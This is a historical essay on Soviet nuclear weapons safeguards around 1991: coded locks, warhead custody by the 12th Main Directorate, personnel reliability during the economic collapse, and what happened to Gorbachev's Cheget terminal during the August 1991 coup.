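On 24 September 1991, a month after the coup had failed, Pavlov and Blair testified together before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They were collaborating on a comparison of the two countries' command systems, so their testimony is best treated as a single account. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, they said that every Soviet long-range weapon, on land or at sea, had an electronic lock that would open only with special codes from the Soviet leadership. Blair wrote the next year that the General Staff was to release these codes to units in the field when the defence minister, acting for the president, told it to.

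According to a description by Blair that De Andreis and Calogero quote, the crew in a launch post needed a "12-digit key" sent down from the top. They had three tries at entering it, a few seconds apart, and if they failed, the equipment shut them out of the launch sequence. The locks also closed again after a time limit. Otherwise, a crew that received the code during a crisis could still have fired on its own after the crisis had passed.

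Officers at the central command post near Moscow were also alerted automatically to unauthorised launch attempts at launch posts or at regimental, divisional or army headquarters, and could deactivate the missiles. Blair adds that they could shut down subordinate command posts as well as launchers. He traces this to the Soviet designers' principle that safeguards should grow stricter as rank rises, since a rogue high command could do far more damage than a rogue crew. The locks could not apply this principle to the General Staff, because they put each officer under the control of those above him, and the only people above the General Staff were political leaders, who did not have the codes.

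Remote disabling must have carried a risk, though neither man is reported to have discussed it. An enemy who found the link Moscow could use to switch off its missiles might have been able to switch them off too. The designers accepted this risk, which is some evidence that they cared a great deal about negative control.

### Charges that destroyed a straying missile

Many Soviet long-range missiles carried an explosive charge that would blow them up in flight if they went off course. American missiles had such charges only on test flights. On Soviet missiles, sensors checked the missile's path against the positions of three stars, and a large enough error set off the charge. De Andreis and Calogero, citing Blair, say the device was common on submarine missiles and somewhat less so on land-based ones.

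The newspaper's account of the Senate hearing gave the impression that the charges would also deal with a missile launched by accident. Blair's 1992 article suggests otherwise. He describes charges that worked automatically when a missile strayed off course during an authorised strike. He lists "command-destruct" devices, with which a government could destroy its own missile after an unauthorised launch, among the things that still needed research and development. If a mutinous crew had somehow fired a missile at its assigned target, the charge would have done nothing, because the missile would have been on course.

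Blair sketched two ways to fill the gap. Officers could send a destruct signal, as safety officers do when a test missile goes wrong, or the missile could destroy itself a few seconds after launch unless it had already received a coded permission to fly. He thought the automatic version could be added to Russian missiles fairly easily, since many already had sensors and a charge on board. He also pointed out that, under a 1971 agreement, each of the two governments had promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its weapons involved in an accident that could start a nuclear war.

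Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, raised the idea of destruct devices for missiles in early 1990, in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch*. The American air force and navy objected that an enemy might learn to trigger the devices and so defeat an American strike. Nunn replied that a country planning a worldwide missile shield ought to be able to build one secure radio link. A federal committee studied destruct devices for missiles and bombs and finished its work in 1992. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) lists five options, from passive devices to a system run jointly by two nations, and finds very little public information on what became of them. Neither side is known to have been able to recall or destroy a missile launched without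 authority.

### Weapons with weak locks or none

Pavlov told the senators that for the tactical weapons, which had fewer locks, "seizure (by terrorists or others) is always possible", as was unauthorised use.

Nobody has published a count of the Soviet tactical weapons that lacked modern locks. In *With all the Turmoil in the Soviet Union, are Moscow's Nukes Safe?* (1990), the Association of the United States Army presumed that most of the 16,000 warheads in the strategic offensive and defensive forces had technical safeguards, and reported that many tactical ones might not. Blair wrote in 1992 that most tactical weapons needed a code from higher authority, but that on most of them the main lock was on the container or launcher, which he did not think was enough. De Andreis and Calogero cite a Russian specialist, Alexander Pikayev, as saying that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical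 devices or none at all. These accounts are compatible. Most tactical weapons had some kind of lock, a smaller number had a good one built into the warhead, and the oldest were the worst protected.

Soviet officers seem to have thought their technical safeguards could be improved. Defence Ministry officials told the Los Angeles Times before the coup that the command was reassessing these safeguards, including electronic locks. *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991) reported their comments just after the coup. Locks were thus still under review in 1991 in the part of the arsenal that worried people most. According to Blair, the withdrawals that Bush and Gorbachev announced that autumn marked most of the poorly locked weapons for destruction.

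A later scare concerned very small charges for sabotage behind enemy lines. Alexander Lebed, a general who had been secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1996, said each was small enough to fit in a case and could be set off by one person. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?*, the charges reportedly lacked the electronic combination locks built into most Soviet tactical weapons. Lebed said he had confirmed that the charges existed but had not had time to find out how many there were. He is a single witness, so his claim about the locks is weak evidence.

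The long-range weapons were not all well protected either. Blair judged that cruise missiles had the poorest technical safeguards in the strategic forces. De Andreis and Calogero cite a report that bomber crews did not need codes from the national leadership for their cruise missiles, although the warheads were normally stored away from the aircraft.

#### Submarines

Submarines were the hardest to control from Moscow because their crews had armed missiles aboard, spent weeks out of sight, and could be out of contact for part of that time. Pavlov and Blair said that Soviet submarine missiles had coded locks like the rest, and De Andreis and Calogero repeat this as a belief among specialists. Several crew members also had to carry out their parts of the launch procedure at the same moment. Blair still found an unauthorised launch from a submarine "less fanciful" than one from a silo.

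*Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a CIA assessment known from a report in the Washington Times, concluded that some submarine crews could probably launch tactical nuclear weapons on their own and might be able to fire their ballistic missiles too. The analysts admitted that their information on Russian release procedures was conflicting and incomplete. The navy's pay and maintenance had been collapsing for five years by then, but late wages do not give a crew the ability to fire. If crews had that ability in 1996, it probably dated from the Cold War, when planners would have wanted a submarine to be able to retaliate after Moscow had been destroyed. It seems safest to assume that in 1991 the crew was the main safeguard on nuclear torpedoes, which the CIA counted among the weapons most at risk.

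### Were Soviet safeguards the strictest in the world?

Blair told the senators that Soviet safeguards were "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power. But in an interview eighteen months earlier, Nunn had agreed with many experts that the Soviet Union had not put adequate safety devices on its weapons, and he blamed poor technology. Blair deserves more trust on Soviet practice because he had interviewed former Soviet missile officers, while Nunn gave no evidence in his interview. Blair's claim also depends on American practice, on which the record is mixed.

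In 1990 the navy was the only American service without PALs on its nuclear weapons. It argued that locks were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence, presumably because a submarine that could not receive a code could not retaliate. Barry Blechman, who directed a research centre in Washington, called the omission an outrage. Some specialists worried most about a new generation of nuclear cruise missiles on smaller ships, where many more sailors would be near them. The committee that reported in 1992 considered coded locks for all nuclear weapons at sea, and NTI concludes that the navy finished adding them to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. For several years after the Soviet collapse, therefore, an American submarine crew needed an authentic order before it was allowed to fire, but it did not need an outside code to make the missiles work.

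Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that before 1977 the code that unlocked American Minuteman missiles was eight zeroes and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. If Blair is right, the lock would not have stopped the crews it was meant to restrain. The episode is also a reason for caution about the Soviet locks, since the evidence for them comes from a few witnesses.

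The table shows the situation in about 1991, according to Blair, De Andreis and Calogero, and the Los Angeles Times. The entry on Soviet torpedoes is an inference from the later CIA assessment.

| Weapons | Soviet locks | American locks |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | Coded locks, General Staff holds the codes | Coded locks |
| Submarine ballistic missiles | Coded locks, by most accounts | None |
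| Bomber weapons | Weaker, especially on cruise missiles | Coded locks |
| Tactical weapons of the army and air force | Uneven, some old warheads with none | PALs |
| Naval tactical weapons | Weak on cruise missiles, probably also on torpedoes | None |

Blair's claim holds for submarine missiles. The locks on the two countries' land-based missiles look about equal, and the Soviet advantage there came from other features, such as remote disabling and the number of officials who had to agree. On tactical weapons, which were the main worry in 1991, the American army and air force were ahead. The reported comparisons were only with the United States, so they do not show how the Soviet Union compared with Britain, France or China. Seven years later, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair wrote more cautiously that Soviet safety features had "often exceeded U.S. standards",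 which fits the evidence better.

### A crew that decides to fire

In 1992 Blair worked through one scenario because supporters of missile defence were using it. In this scenario, the crew of a launch post controls ten SS-18 missiles, which carry a hundred warheads in total, and decides to fire. Blair assumed a crew of two, while De Andreis and Calogero put the minimum at three.

An unauthorized launch requires everybody in the post to agree, because one person who refuses can block the procedure. His colleagues might overpower him, but that would take time and would be hard to hide from headquarters. Even if they all agree, in peacetime the system is not connected to carry a launch order, and the crew do not have the code. If they tried to guess the random twelve-digit code, their chance of success would be about three in a trillion, because the equipment locks them out after three failures.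 By then the attempt would have registered near Moscow, where officers can disable all ten missiles.

Blair called the scenario fanciful, and for a crew acting alone he was surely right. The conspirators would need help from somebody who had the codes, and it is not certain how many people did. The CIA assessment of 1996 states that the General Staff held all the unlock codes, but also that command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, below the General Staff, were technically able to launch without it. These statements are hard to reconcile unless copies of the codes, or some equivalent, existed lower down. Blair cites a warning in the CIA's work that the codes might have been distributed fairly widely to alternative command centres. The Soviet Union had good reason to do that because it expected to lose its capital in the first minutes of a war, but each extra copy would have given conspirators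 another possible way to obtain a code.

### A group with a captured warhead

In the second case, the guards have failed and nationalists, or soldiers who have changed sides, have a tactical warhead.

Kramer was all but certain that unauthorised people could not use a Soviet nuclear weapon. He wrote that the weapons needed two sets of codes, one from the national leadership and one from the Defence Ministry. He admitted that he could not be absolutely sure, because precise information on Soviet warhead design was unavailable. Western analysts had once learned about the design from the fallout of Soviet tests, but testing in the atmosphere stopped in 1963. The Los Angeles Times' *How Worrisome the Soviet Nuke Problem?* reported a similar view, that nobody could explode a stolen warhead without a code.

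Kramer's argument is too strong as a claim about all warheads. It applies to a modern weapon with a lock inside it, which a group that seized it could not set off without expert knowledge and a good deal of time. If the lock was on the launcher or the container, the group may have left it behind. The remaining obstacles would then be whatever sensors the warhead had and the group's ignorance of how it worked. An old warhead might have had no lock at all.

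Remote disabling might not have helped, because the reported Soviet systems acted on missile launchers and command posts. In 1992 Blair was still recommending that nuclear states develop ways for senior officers to disable weapons by radio after attackers overpowered the local guards.

Who captures a weapon matters as much as its lock. Outsiders with a warhead would have no launcher or training, but a mutinous army unit might have both. Blair warned that in a collapsing society, military units themselves could be involved in a breach of security. Captors could also profit from a weapon without exploding it. The CIA assessment treated nuclear blackmail by conspirators inside the armed forces as a separate concern, and a government facing such a threat could not be sure that the lock would hold.

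### How long a lock holds

The CIA, like Blair, thought any lock could eventually be defeated. In 1996 it estimated that someone could probably defeat the blocking devices on Russian weapons within days or weeks, depending on the weapon. Pavlov's testimony and Pikayev's remark suggest that the locks on the oldest tactical warheads could have been defeated much faster.

Whether the locks would delay attackers long enough depended on what the army could do in the meantime. A Defence Ministry spokesman, Vladimir Lyashchenko, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that if anyone attacked a depot, the plan was to seal off the area with assault helicopters, paratroopers and airborne brigades and then crush the attackers. A lock that lasted two days would probably have been ample against the kind of raid people feared in the Caucasus. The plan depended on the paratroopers obeying, their commanders agreeing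 on whom they served, and somebody in Moscow giving the order.

If the army stopped working as one organisation, as Blair feared it might, the same lock would protect much less, because troops might not arrive in time to recover the weapon. A new government with warheads on its territory, as Ukraine had from December 1991, could count on having years to get past the locks, and sending paratroopers to retrieve the warheads would risk a war.

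## Warhead custody and the people who handled the weapons

A lock gives the defenders time, but it matters only once thieves or mutineers have a warhead. To get most Soviet warheads, they would have had to deal with the 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry (12th GUMO, after its Russian initials), an organisation most Soviet officers knew almost nothing about. It stored, guarded, moved and released the warheads, while the combat units had the missiles, aircraft and guns. Blair's list of Soviet safeguards begins with this split into two chains of command and ends with the coded locks. Because of the split, neither a rebellious regiment nor rebellious custodians would have had both a warhead and the means to fire it.

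### From the factories to the custodians

The nuclear industry kept the weapons until 1958, when the 12th Main Directorate took over custody. Podvig believes the industry would probably have released them to the armed forces only on a joint decision by the political and military leaders.

Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, traces the directorate to a department that the Defence Ministry set up in September 1947 to study American nuclear weapons. The department became a main directorate after the first Soviet test in 1949, joined the new Strategic Rocket Forces in 1959, and returned to the ministry as a separate body in 1974. By these dates, the people who kept every service's warheads had belonged to one of the services for fifteen years, and the independence that Blair thought so important was only seventeen years old in 1991.

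Some older Western accounts give the KGB a much larger role. Handler cites John Barron's claim, in a 1974 book on the KGB, that the agency kept custody of the warheads until the late 1960s because the leadership feared that the army might use them in an internal struggle. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s, reported that elite KGB troops guarded the depots while the army's artillery chief controlled them. Barron's version is hard to reconcile with Podvig's, which draws on the directorate's semi-official history, *Born of the Atomic Era* (2007). Penkovsky's is easier to accept, since one organisation can guard a depot while another controls the warheads inside.

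The custodians handed warheads over to the forces when fetching them from storage would have taken too long. For the silo missiles of the late 1960s, they fitted each warhead after the missile was in place and fuelled, then passed the weapon to its crew. Ships' crews had already been taking custody of their nuclear weapons for some years, because nobody could deliver a warhead to a submarine on patrol.

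Tactical weapons on land mostly stayed in the depots. Igor Sutyagin, a former Soviet air-defence officer, writes that the crews of aircraft and launchers never touched, and very rarely saw, the warheads meant for them. Air-defence units were an exception, according to his *Atomic Accounting* (2012). They had to be ready at all times, so their warheads were kept close by, in a technical sub-unit under separate control that could issue them only on a direct order from the General Staff. The warheads that nationalists reportedly tried to seize at Baku in January 1990 belonged to the air defence forces.

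### How separate the two chains were

Other soldiers called the custodians the "mute" troops. N. Saichuk, who has written about them from declassified documents and officers' recollections, says in *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"* that their units answered only to the 12th Main Directorate. Saichuk quotes a 1964 report in which the chief of staff of the Kyiv Military District wrote that his headquarters did not correspond with the units on his territory and had no accurate information about their real names or locations.

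Handler describes custody as split between the 12th Main Directorate and the armed services. The directorate ran the large central depots, which he puts at 29 for the whole Soviet Union. Each of the five services had its own depots nearer the troops, under its armaments branch, and a "Sixth Directorate" that received warheads from the central depots and oversaw their safety and accounting. Russian analysts whom Handler cites say that the 12th Main Directorate supervised the service depots but that the services had administrative command of them. American officials counted more than 500 storage sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1990, so the great majority were not central depots. The directorate began to take over the services' warheads only in 1998. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), it now handles every weapon that is not mounted on its missile or aircraft.

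Handler's version fits the incidents Saichuk himself relates. At a central depot the separation was nearly complete. At an army's own depot, the officer who kept the warheads and the officer who kept the missiles could both serve under the same general, who could dismiss either of them.

### How a tactical warhead left its depot

The steps below are for the warhead of a short-range army missile in peacetime, as Saichuk describes them.

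1. **The order.** A depot could issue warheads to the troops only on a written order from the chief of the General Staff. He could stop a release by not signing, and the head of the depot could stop it by refusing any other kind of order.
2. **Entry to the store.** Only four of an army's senior officers had access: the commander, the chief of staff, the head of the political department and the head of rocket and artillery weapons. A log recorded who went in, when, and for how long. Other visitors needed the agreement of the head of the special department, as the army called its resident counter-intelligence officers. He could report an irregularity to his own superiors without going through the army.
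3. **The convoy.** Custodians loaded the warheads into vehicles that kept them at the right temperature and drove them to the troops, with their own guards, cranes and radios. Some of these marches covered 500 kilometres. The officer in charge of the convoy could have refused to set out or turned back.
4. **The meeting.** The convoy and the missile troops met at a point agreed in advance, and the transfer began on a radio signal. Whoever controlled the signal could withhold it.
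5. **Mounting the warhead.** Specialists from the custodial units, rather than the missile troops, attached the warhead and made the final preparations. If they had refused, the missile troops would have had a warhead that they were not trained to fit.

Some weapons then also had to be unlocked with a code. A general who wanted a warhead without authority therefore needed the depot staff, the convoy and the fitting crew to cooperate, and the counter-intelligence officer not to report him.

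The separation of custodians from troops was a peacetime safeguard, and planners intended it to end quickly in war. Once the General Staff had released the weapons, each army's mobile depot was to come under that army's command. The directorate rehearsed this transfer in 1981 in an exercise called Uranium-6. War plans for the troops in the Odessa district allowed for up to 600 nuclear weapons in their first operation, more than the district's depots held in peacetime, so the custodians also practised bringing in the rest by rail.

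The custody rules were tested at the end of 1975, when General Viktor Kulikov, the chief of the General Staff and the only man who could lawfully order a release, visited a missile division and gave its depot a spoken order to bring out four warheads. The head of the depot refused. He came to the command post and asked to speak to Kulikov alone, because the subject was top secret, and Kulikov conceded that he was right. Saichuk says such misunderstandings were common because secrecy left even very senior commanders with only a rough idea of how the custodians worked. It is encouraging that a depot chief would refuse an officer so far above him, but Kulikov had no pressing need for the warheads and could have got them with a written order.

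The following year in Belorussia, Lieutenant-General G. G. Armenopolov, commander of the 28th Army, inspected his nuclear depot with people the special department had not cleared. He found that 90 per cent of the vehicles for moving and loading missiles had flat tyres. To demonstrate the problem, he declared a combat alert and ordered the depot to deliver six warheads to his missile brigade within four hours. The head of the special department told him that he was abusing his authority and threatened to report him. Armenopolov stationed his chief of signals at the communications console with orders to let nobody contact the district headquarters or Moscow.

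Fourteen hours later, no vehicle had managed to leave. In Saichuk's account, nobody at the depot asked for a written order, and the warheads stayed in their bunker because of the state of the tyres. The army's leadership then dismissed the commanders of the depot and the vehicle unit for being unready. Armenopolov told the story himself and plainly enjoyed it, so he may have exaggerated his defiance of counter-intelligence, but he had no evident reason to invent his own breach of the rules. If the story is roughly true, a confident general could block the independent channel to Moscow for most of a day and have his order for warheads taken seriously.

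### The custodians and their towns

Blair says the custodians were attached to the General Staff and subordinate to the defence minister. Only some of them can have been the "elite volunteers" he describes, because the depots also had conscripts. Saichuk gives the full staff of one central depot, Makarov-1 near Kyiv, as a little over 100 officers, about 60 warrant officers, some 700 conscripts and 430 civilian employees. The conscripts probably did much of the driving and guarding. In July 1984 a command vehicle crashed during a mobile depot's march because its conscript driver had fallen asleep.

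Less is documented about how the state vetted these people than about how it housed them. Makarov-1 covered 1,800 hectares inside 17 kilometres of fence, and a battalion guarded it and ran its electrified barriers. A closed town of 3,200 people, 937 of them children, stood beside the bunkers. It had 966 flats, a school, a kindergarten, shops, and a hospital with maternity and children's departments. A flat there was a considerable reward for a Soviet officer with a family, and he would lose it if he lost his post. The town was also easy to watch, because the KGB and the Interior Ministry both had offices there and residents could not easily receive strangers.

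Other depots were much poorer. A colonel who visited one near the Black Sea found warheads packed in what looked like ordinary sealed barrels. When he asked what the staff did if the air became too dry, the chief engineer said they put open containers of water on the floor.

The KGB and the Communist Party supervised the custodians separately. The special departments belonged and reported to the KGB. The head of an army's political department, who was responsible for the troops' loyalty, was one of the four officers allowed into the warhead store. For the missile crews, who had no separate custodian, the state relied on rules requiring several officers to act together and on what Blair calls feedback loops, which let higher headquarters closely monitor the units below.

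The United States relied more on a formal scheme, now called the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duty and removes those whose health or conduct raises doubts. Congress received data on the program, then called the "human reliability program", at a hearing in the 1970s. Such screening does not guarantee reliability either. Tertrais recalls in the volume he edited with Sokolski that Senator Nunn visited a NATO nuclear base in the mid-1970s and found demoralised guards who told of regular drinking and drug use.

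Soviet supervision did not catch everything. In February 1982 a vehicle for carrying warheads caught fire while officers of a mobile depot in western Ukraine were demonstrating it. They had been keeping cans of petrol in the warhead compartment. Saichuk mentions no warhead aboard. The officers hid the loss, hoping to patch the vehicle up until it was due for scrapping, and their army's headquarters learned of the fire only in 1986. Podvig knows of no accident involving a Soviet tactical nuclear weapon, and notes that the directorate's semi-official history does not mention one. He attributes this to the separation of nuclear work from ordinary military work. He is probably right that there was no disaster, but the four-year concealment of the fire suggests that smaller accidents could perhaps have been hidden permanently.

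### The alert order that one division obeyed

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a false alert order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. One division obeyed it, but the officers at the other centres decided that it was a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

Making the right decision required them to depart from the written procedure. The depot chief who refused Kulikov had instead kept to the written rule, even against a general. Negative control needs officers who can do either, and no manual can specify in advance which is right. To that extent, the episode is good evidence that trained judgement was widespread in the missile force and not confined to one cool-headed individual.

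The 1970s case is weaker evidence of how the same officers would have behaved in a political crisis. Podvig suggests that Soviet officers tended to dismiss false alarms because they knew their equipment was unreliable and expected a nuclear war to come only after a long period of tension. Both reasons would have made a sudden alert order in a quiet year look like a fault. In August 1991, an order to raise the alert would have come from real superiors during a real emergency. Nobody in the 1970s case had to defy a commander he knew or choose between two men who each claimed to be in charge.

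The numbers can also be interpreted less favourably. Nearly every command centre in the Rocket Forces would have failed to carry out the order if it had been genuine. If a false launch order had ever got through, one division obeying it would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Pay, housing and loyalty from 1990 to 1993

By the spring of 1991 the Soviet authorities seemed less confident. Gertz (1991) reported in *Status of Soviet weapons concerns CIA director* that a Soviet review of the safeguards on the army's nuclear weapons had alarmed the CIA. Its director, William Webster, said there were signs that the Soviets were "not as sure as they were before".

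In the economic collapse that followed, Russian inflation reached an estimated 2,200 per cent in 1992, according to Sokov. At that rate, an officer whose pay stayed the same would be able to buy less than a twentieth as much at the end of the year as at the start. The closed towns became less attractive, because a flat and a kindergarten place were worth less when the shops were empty or too expensive.

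The custodians also had more work than ever, since thousands of tactical warheads were coming back to Russia. General Sergei Zelentsov, then head of the 12th Main Directorate, said in the spring of 1992 that every storage facility was full. Handler cites two Russian estimates, which put the depots in rear areas at 135 to 220 per cent and 118 to 207 per cent of their nominal capacity. Sokov adds that staff at some sites had trouble keeping the air at the right temperature and humidity. This is plausible, since at least one depot had been controlling humidity with open containers of water.

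Funding did not run out everywhere at once. Valeri Shimko, a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the armed forces had spent 60 to 65 per cent more than their budget allowed in the first quarter of 1992. It is unclear how much of this money reached the depots.

The most vivid reports of hardship date from several years after the Soviet collapse. Blair's paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, described power companies cutting off nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and thieves who disrupted work at some nuclear sites seven times in the autumn of 1996 by digging up communications cables for the metal. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) reported that shortages of housing and food had demoralised the Rocket Forces, the missile submarine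 crews and the warhead custodians, and that crews were getting less training. In 1995 General Yevgeny Maslin, by then responsible for the security of the warheads, publicly acknowledged the danger, according to the Jamestown Foundation. These reports are poor evidence of conditions in 1991, when the custodians had been through much less.

Discontent also became political in 1992. Officers had begun to elect assemblies in their units, at first as a kind of trade union. In January an All-Army Conference in Moscow demanded that the leaders of all the new states appear before it. Only Boris Yeltsin and Nursultan Nazarbaev, the president of Kazakhstan, came. Sokov writes that the meeting nearly got out of hand before Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who headed the Commonwealth joint command, calmed it by promising to fight for a single army. Sokov does not say whether any of the custodians attended, but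 their superiors could see that the army was learning it could bargain with governments.

In a later chapter of the volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais, Feaver concludes from Sokov's evidence that military professionalism in general depends partly on money, so a state that stops paying its officers weakens the professionalism that keeps them reliable. Professionalism also depends on having a state to serve. Soviet custodians had learned their professional habits serving the Soviet Union, and once it was gone it was unclear where their loyalty would lie. Feaver links this to an older argument by pessimists about nuclear control, that control devices are only as good as the procedures around them, and procedures only as good as the people who carry them out.

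The evidence from Ukraine partly supports him. By the autumn of 1992 the Ukrainian government was paying the support staff of the missile forces on its territory, deciding their promotions and requiring them to swear allegiance. The custodians there eventually came over to Ukraine, but Sokov found that they took much longer than the missile and bomber crews, and that the last of them changed sides only in 1993. Their separate chain of command, which ran straight to Moscow, may have kept them on Moscow's side longer than pay alone would have.

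The custodians' record on theft was better than Feaver's argument would suggest. Poverty did lead people to steal elsewhere in the nuclear system. Sokov reports that in 1992 an insider stole weapons-grade material without having a buyer in mind, and that the authorities discovered the loss by accident. No custodian is known to have stolen a warhead, although the custodians were paid in the same collapsing currency. Good character may be part of the explanation, but a warhead was also much harder to steal. A factory worker could take material a little at a time and hope that the paper records would hide the loss. A warhead is a single heavy object with a serial number, and to remove one, a custodian would have needed accomplices, a vehicle and a way past guards who knew him. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* accordingly identifies transport, when the warheads were outside the fence, as the main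 weakness.

Custodians in Russia itself spent hardly any time without the state that Feaver says they needed. They kept working for the same directorate in the same ministry buildings when Yeltsin replaced Gorbachev as the president above them in December 1991. Their position had been more awkward four months earlier. The directorate took its orders from the General Staff and the defence minister, and on 19 August 1991 the defence minister was one of the men trying to seize power. So was the head of the KGB, whose officers watched the custodians for signs of disloyalty.

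## The August 1991 coup

The people who tried to take power from Gorbachev in August 1991 held several of the posts that were supposed to keep Soviet nuclear weapons safe. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, had one of the three Chegets. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chairman, controlled the president's bodyguards and telephone lines. Gennady Yanayev, the vice president, was next in line as supreme commander. General Valentin Varennikov, commander of the Ground Forces, flew to the Crimea to confront Gorbachev.

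### What the plotters wanted

The coup plotters wanted to preserve the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had negotiated a new Union Treaty, to be signed on 20 August, that would give the republics much more autonomy. The National Security Archive (2021) treats that date as a main trigger of the coup. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), an American military study, names Kryuchkov as the probable ringleader and finds that Yazov joined mainly to stop the signing, which he thought would break up the country. Varennikov made a similar argument to Gorbachev in person, saying that the treaty contradicted the March 1991 referendum, in which most voters had chosen to keep the Union.

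The coup leaders needed Gorbachev to approve a state of emergency or stand aside, and he did neither. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Diary of a Doomed Coup* (1991), a reconstruction from interviews with participants and eyewitnesses, the plot should have succeeded, but it fractured the union its leaders had meant to save.

Nuclear weapons played little part in the coup. Sokov calls them a marginal issue for the Soviet leaders and public, though they were the main concern of foreign governments. In November 1990 Yazov had declared that the arsenal would remain "in the hands of the unified armed forces", the Los Angeles Times reported. He wanted to stop the republics from dividing it, and using the weapons would not have helped him do that.

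According to Sokov, the plotters decided on 17 August to cut Gorbachev's communications. Kryuchkov later wrote that the purpose was to keep him from calling Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, or President Bush. The cutoff also disconnected Gorbachev's Cheget, which relied on the KGB's lines.

### Foros, 18 August

Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast, and planned to fly back to Moscow on 19 August. The officers who looked after his Cheget worked in a guest house about a hundred metres from his own. Their testimony, in Tsypkin's translation, gives the fullest account of what happened to the Cheget.

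Two operators, Lieutenant Colonels Vladimir Kirillov and I. Antipov, and a signals officer, Captain V. Mironov, were on duty on 18 August. At 16:32 their equipment signalled that all their lines had failed, and the television screen went blank. They still had a radio telephone to the government exchange at Mukhalatka, further along the coast. Kirillov asked to be connected to his command in Moscow and was told that the exchange had no contact with anybody. At 16:35 Mironov asked for an explanation and was told only that there had been "a breakdown".

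About five minutes later General Vyacheslav Generalov, the KGB officer responsible for the leaders' holiday residences, knocked on the door and took Kirillov to see Varennikov. Varennikov asked about the communications centre, and Kirillov told him the lines were dead. Varennikov replied that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that the president knew all about it.

Within ten minutes, Kirillov had learned that the failure was deliberate. He had only Varennikov's word that Gorbachev had agreed to it, and he could not check, because the direct line to the president's house was dead too. He kept trying to reach Moscow, but after 17:00 the exchange at Mukhalatka stopped answering. The guards said they knew nothing. General Plekhanov, who headed the KGB's bodyguard directorate, told him it was none of his business and to keep working.

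The visitors left by about 17:25, but Generalov stayed. At around 19:00 he told Kirillov that all security questions now had to go through him. Kirillov asked to see his commander, Colonel V. Vasil'ev. Generalov refused and said that if Vasil'ev came in, he would not be allowed out.

Kirillov and his colleagues were supposed to take orders only from the president. The translated testimony mentions no attempt by any of them to go to Gorbachev's house for orders. The KGB's guards controlled movement in the compound, so an attempt would probably have failed. Tsypkin thinks habit mattered as much as force, because the officers and their superiors had learned over decades to fear the KGB and so accepted its interference in a chain of command where it had no legitimate role.

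### The terminal goes to Moscow

Vasil'ev and the other off-duty officers were staying at a military holiday home in nearby Alupka, where they had no radio, television or telephone of their own. When he came to change the watch on the morning of 19 August, a colonel in the uniform of the KGB border guards told him that his pass was no longer valid. The colonel saw that Vasil'ev's party knew nothing of the coup and gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard the Emergency Committee announce that Gorbachev was too ill to continue as president. They knew this was false, because Gorbachev was in good health and nobody had cancelled his flight. After more than an hour the colonel came back with Generalov's decision that the watch would not change, and they returned to Alupka.

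In Moscow, Colonel Boldyrev had gone home the evening before without knowing why the line was down. He heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio before work. At 7:45 a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable a kilometre and a half from Foros. Boldyrev testified that he then understood the rock slide was a cover story. He tried to telephone his officers and reached the government exchange in Yalta, which would not connect him.

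At 8:30 General V. G. Denisov, the head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, ordered Boldyrev to bring the president's terminal and its officers back to Moscow. Boldyrev replied that he could not reach them. The General Staff held the unlock codes for the strategic arsenal, but it could not telephone its own men that morning until Denisov made a call and Kryuchkov's deputy at the KGB, Ageev, gave permission. The KGB's lines then began to work again.

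Boldyrev reached Vasil'ev and told him to gather everyone for a flight from the military airfield at Belbek. Vasil'ev objected that he could not get the duty watch out of the president's compound, and Denisov promised that this would be all right. By 14:00 Kirillov's watch had left with the equipment, about 29 hours after coming on duty. At 19:40 the whole group took off in the president's aircraft. By then somebody, whom the prosecutors do not name, had erased the terminal's magnetic memory, making the terminal useless. Representatives of the General Staff met the aircraft in Moscow and took the equipment and the officers' personal weapons.

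Newspapers around the world soon reported that the plotters had seized the codes for the Soviet arsenal. Stars and Stripes' *Coup leaders possessed nuclear codes* (1991) attributed the claim to Vladimir Lysenko, a Russian member of parliament who had flown to the Crimea with the group that went to bring Gorbachev home. The terminal had been taken from Gorbachev, as Lysenko said, but it spent the first day of the coup in a guest house, cut off from every network, and no longer worked by the time it reached Moscow.

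According to Sokov, Yazov learned on the morning of 19 August that the terminal was still at Foros and ordered its return himself. Boldyrev then got permission from the KGB, flew to the Crimea and brought it back, reaching Moscow after 19:00. In the officers' testimony, Boldyrev arranged everything by telephone and the aircraft did not leave the Crimea until 19:40. Sokov's main source is a book that Stepankov, one of the two prosecutors, published in 2011, so both versions come from the same investigation. The testimony is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and closer to the events. But if Sokov is right about Yazov, a leader of the coup took a personal interest in the terminal, whereas Denisov's order alone could have been a staff officer's decision to recover secret equipment.

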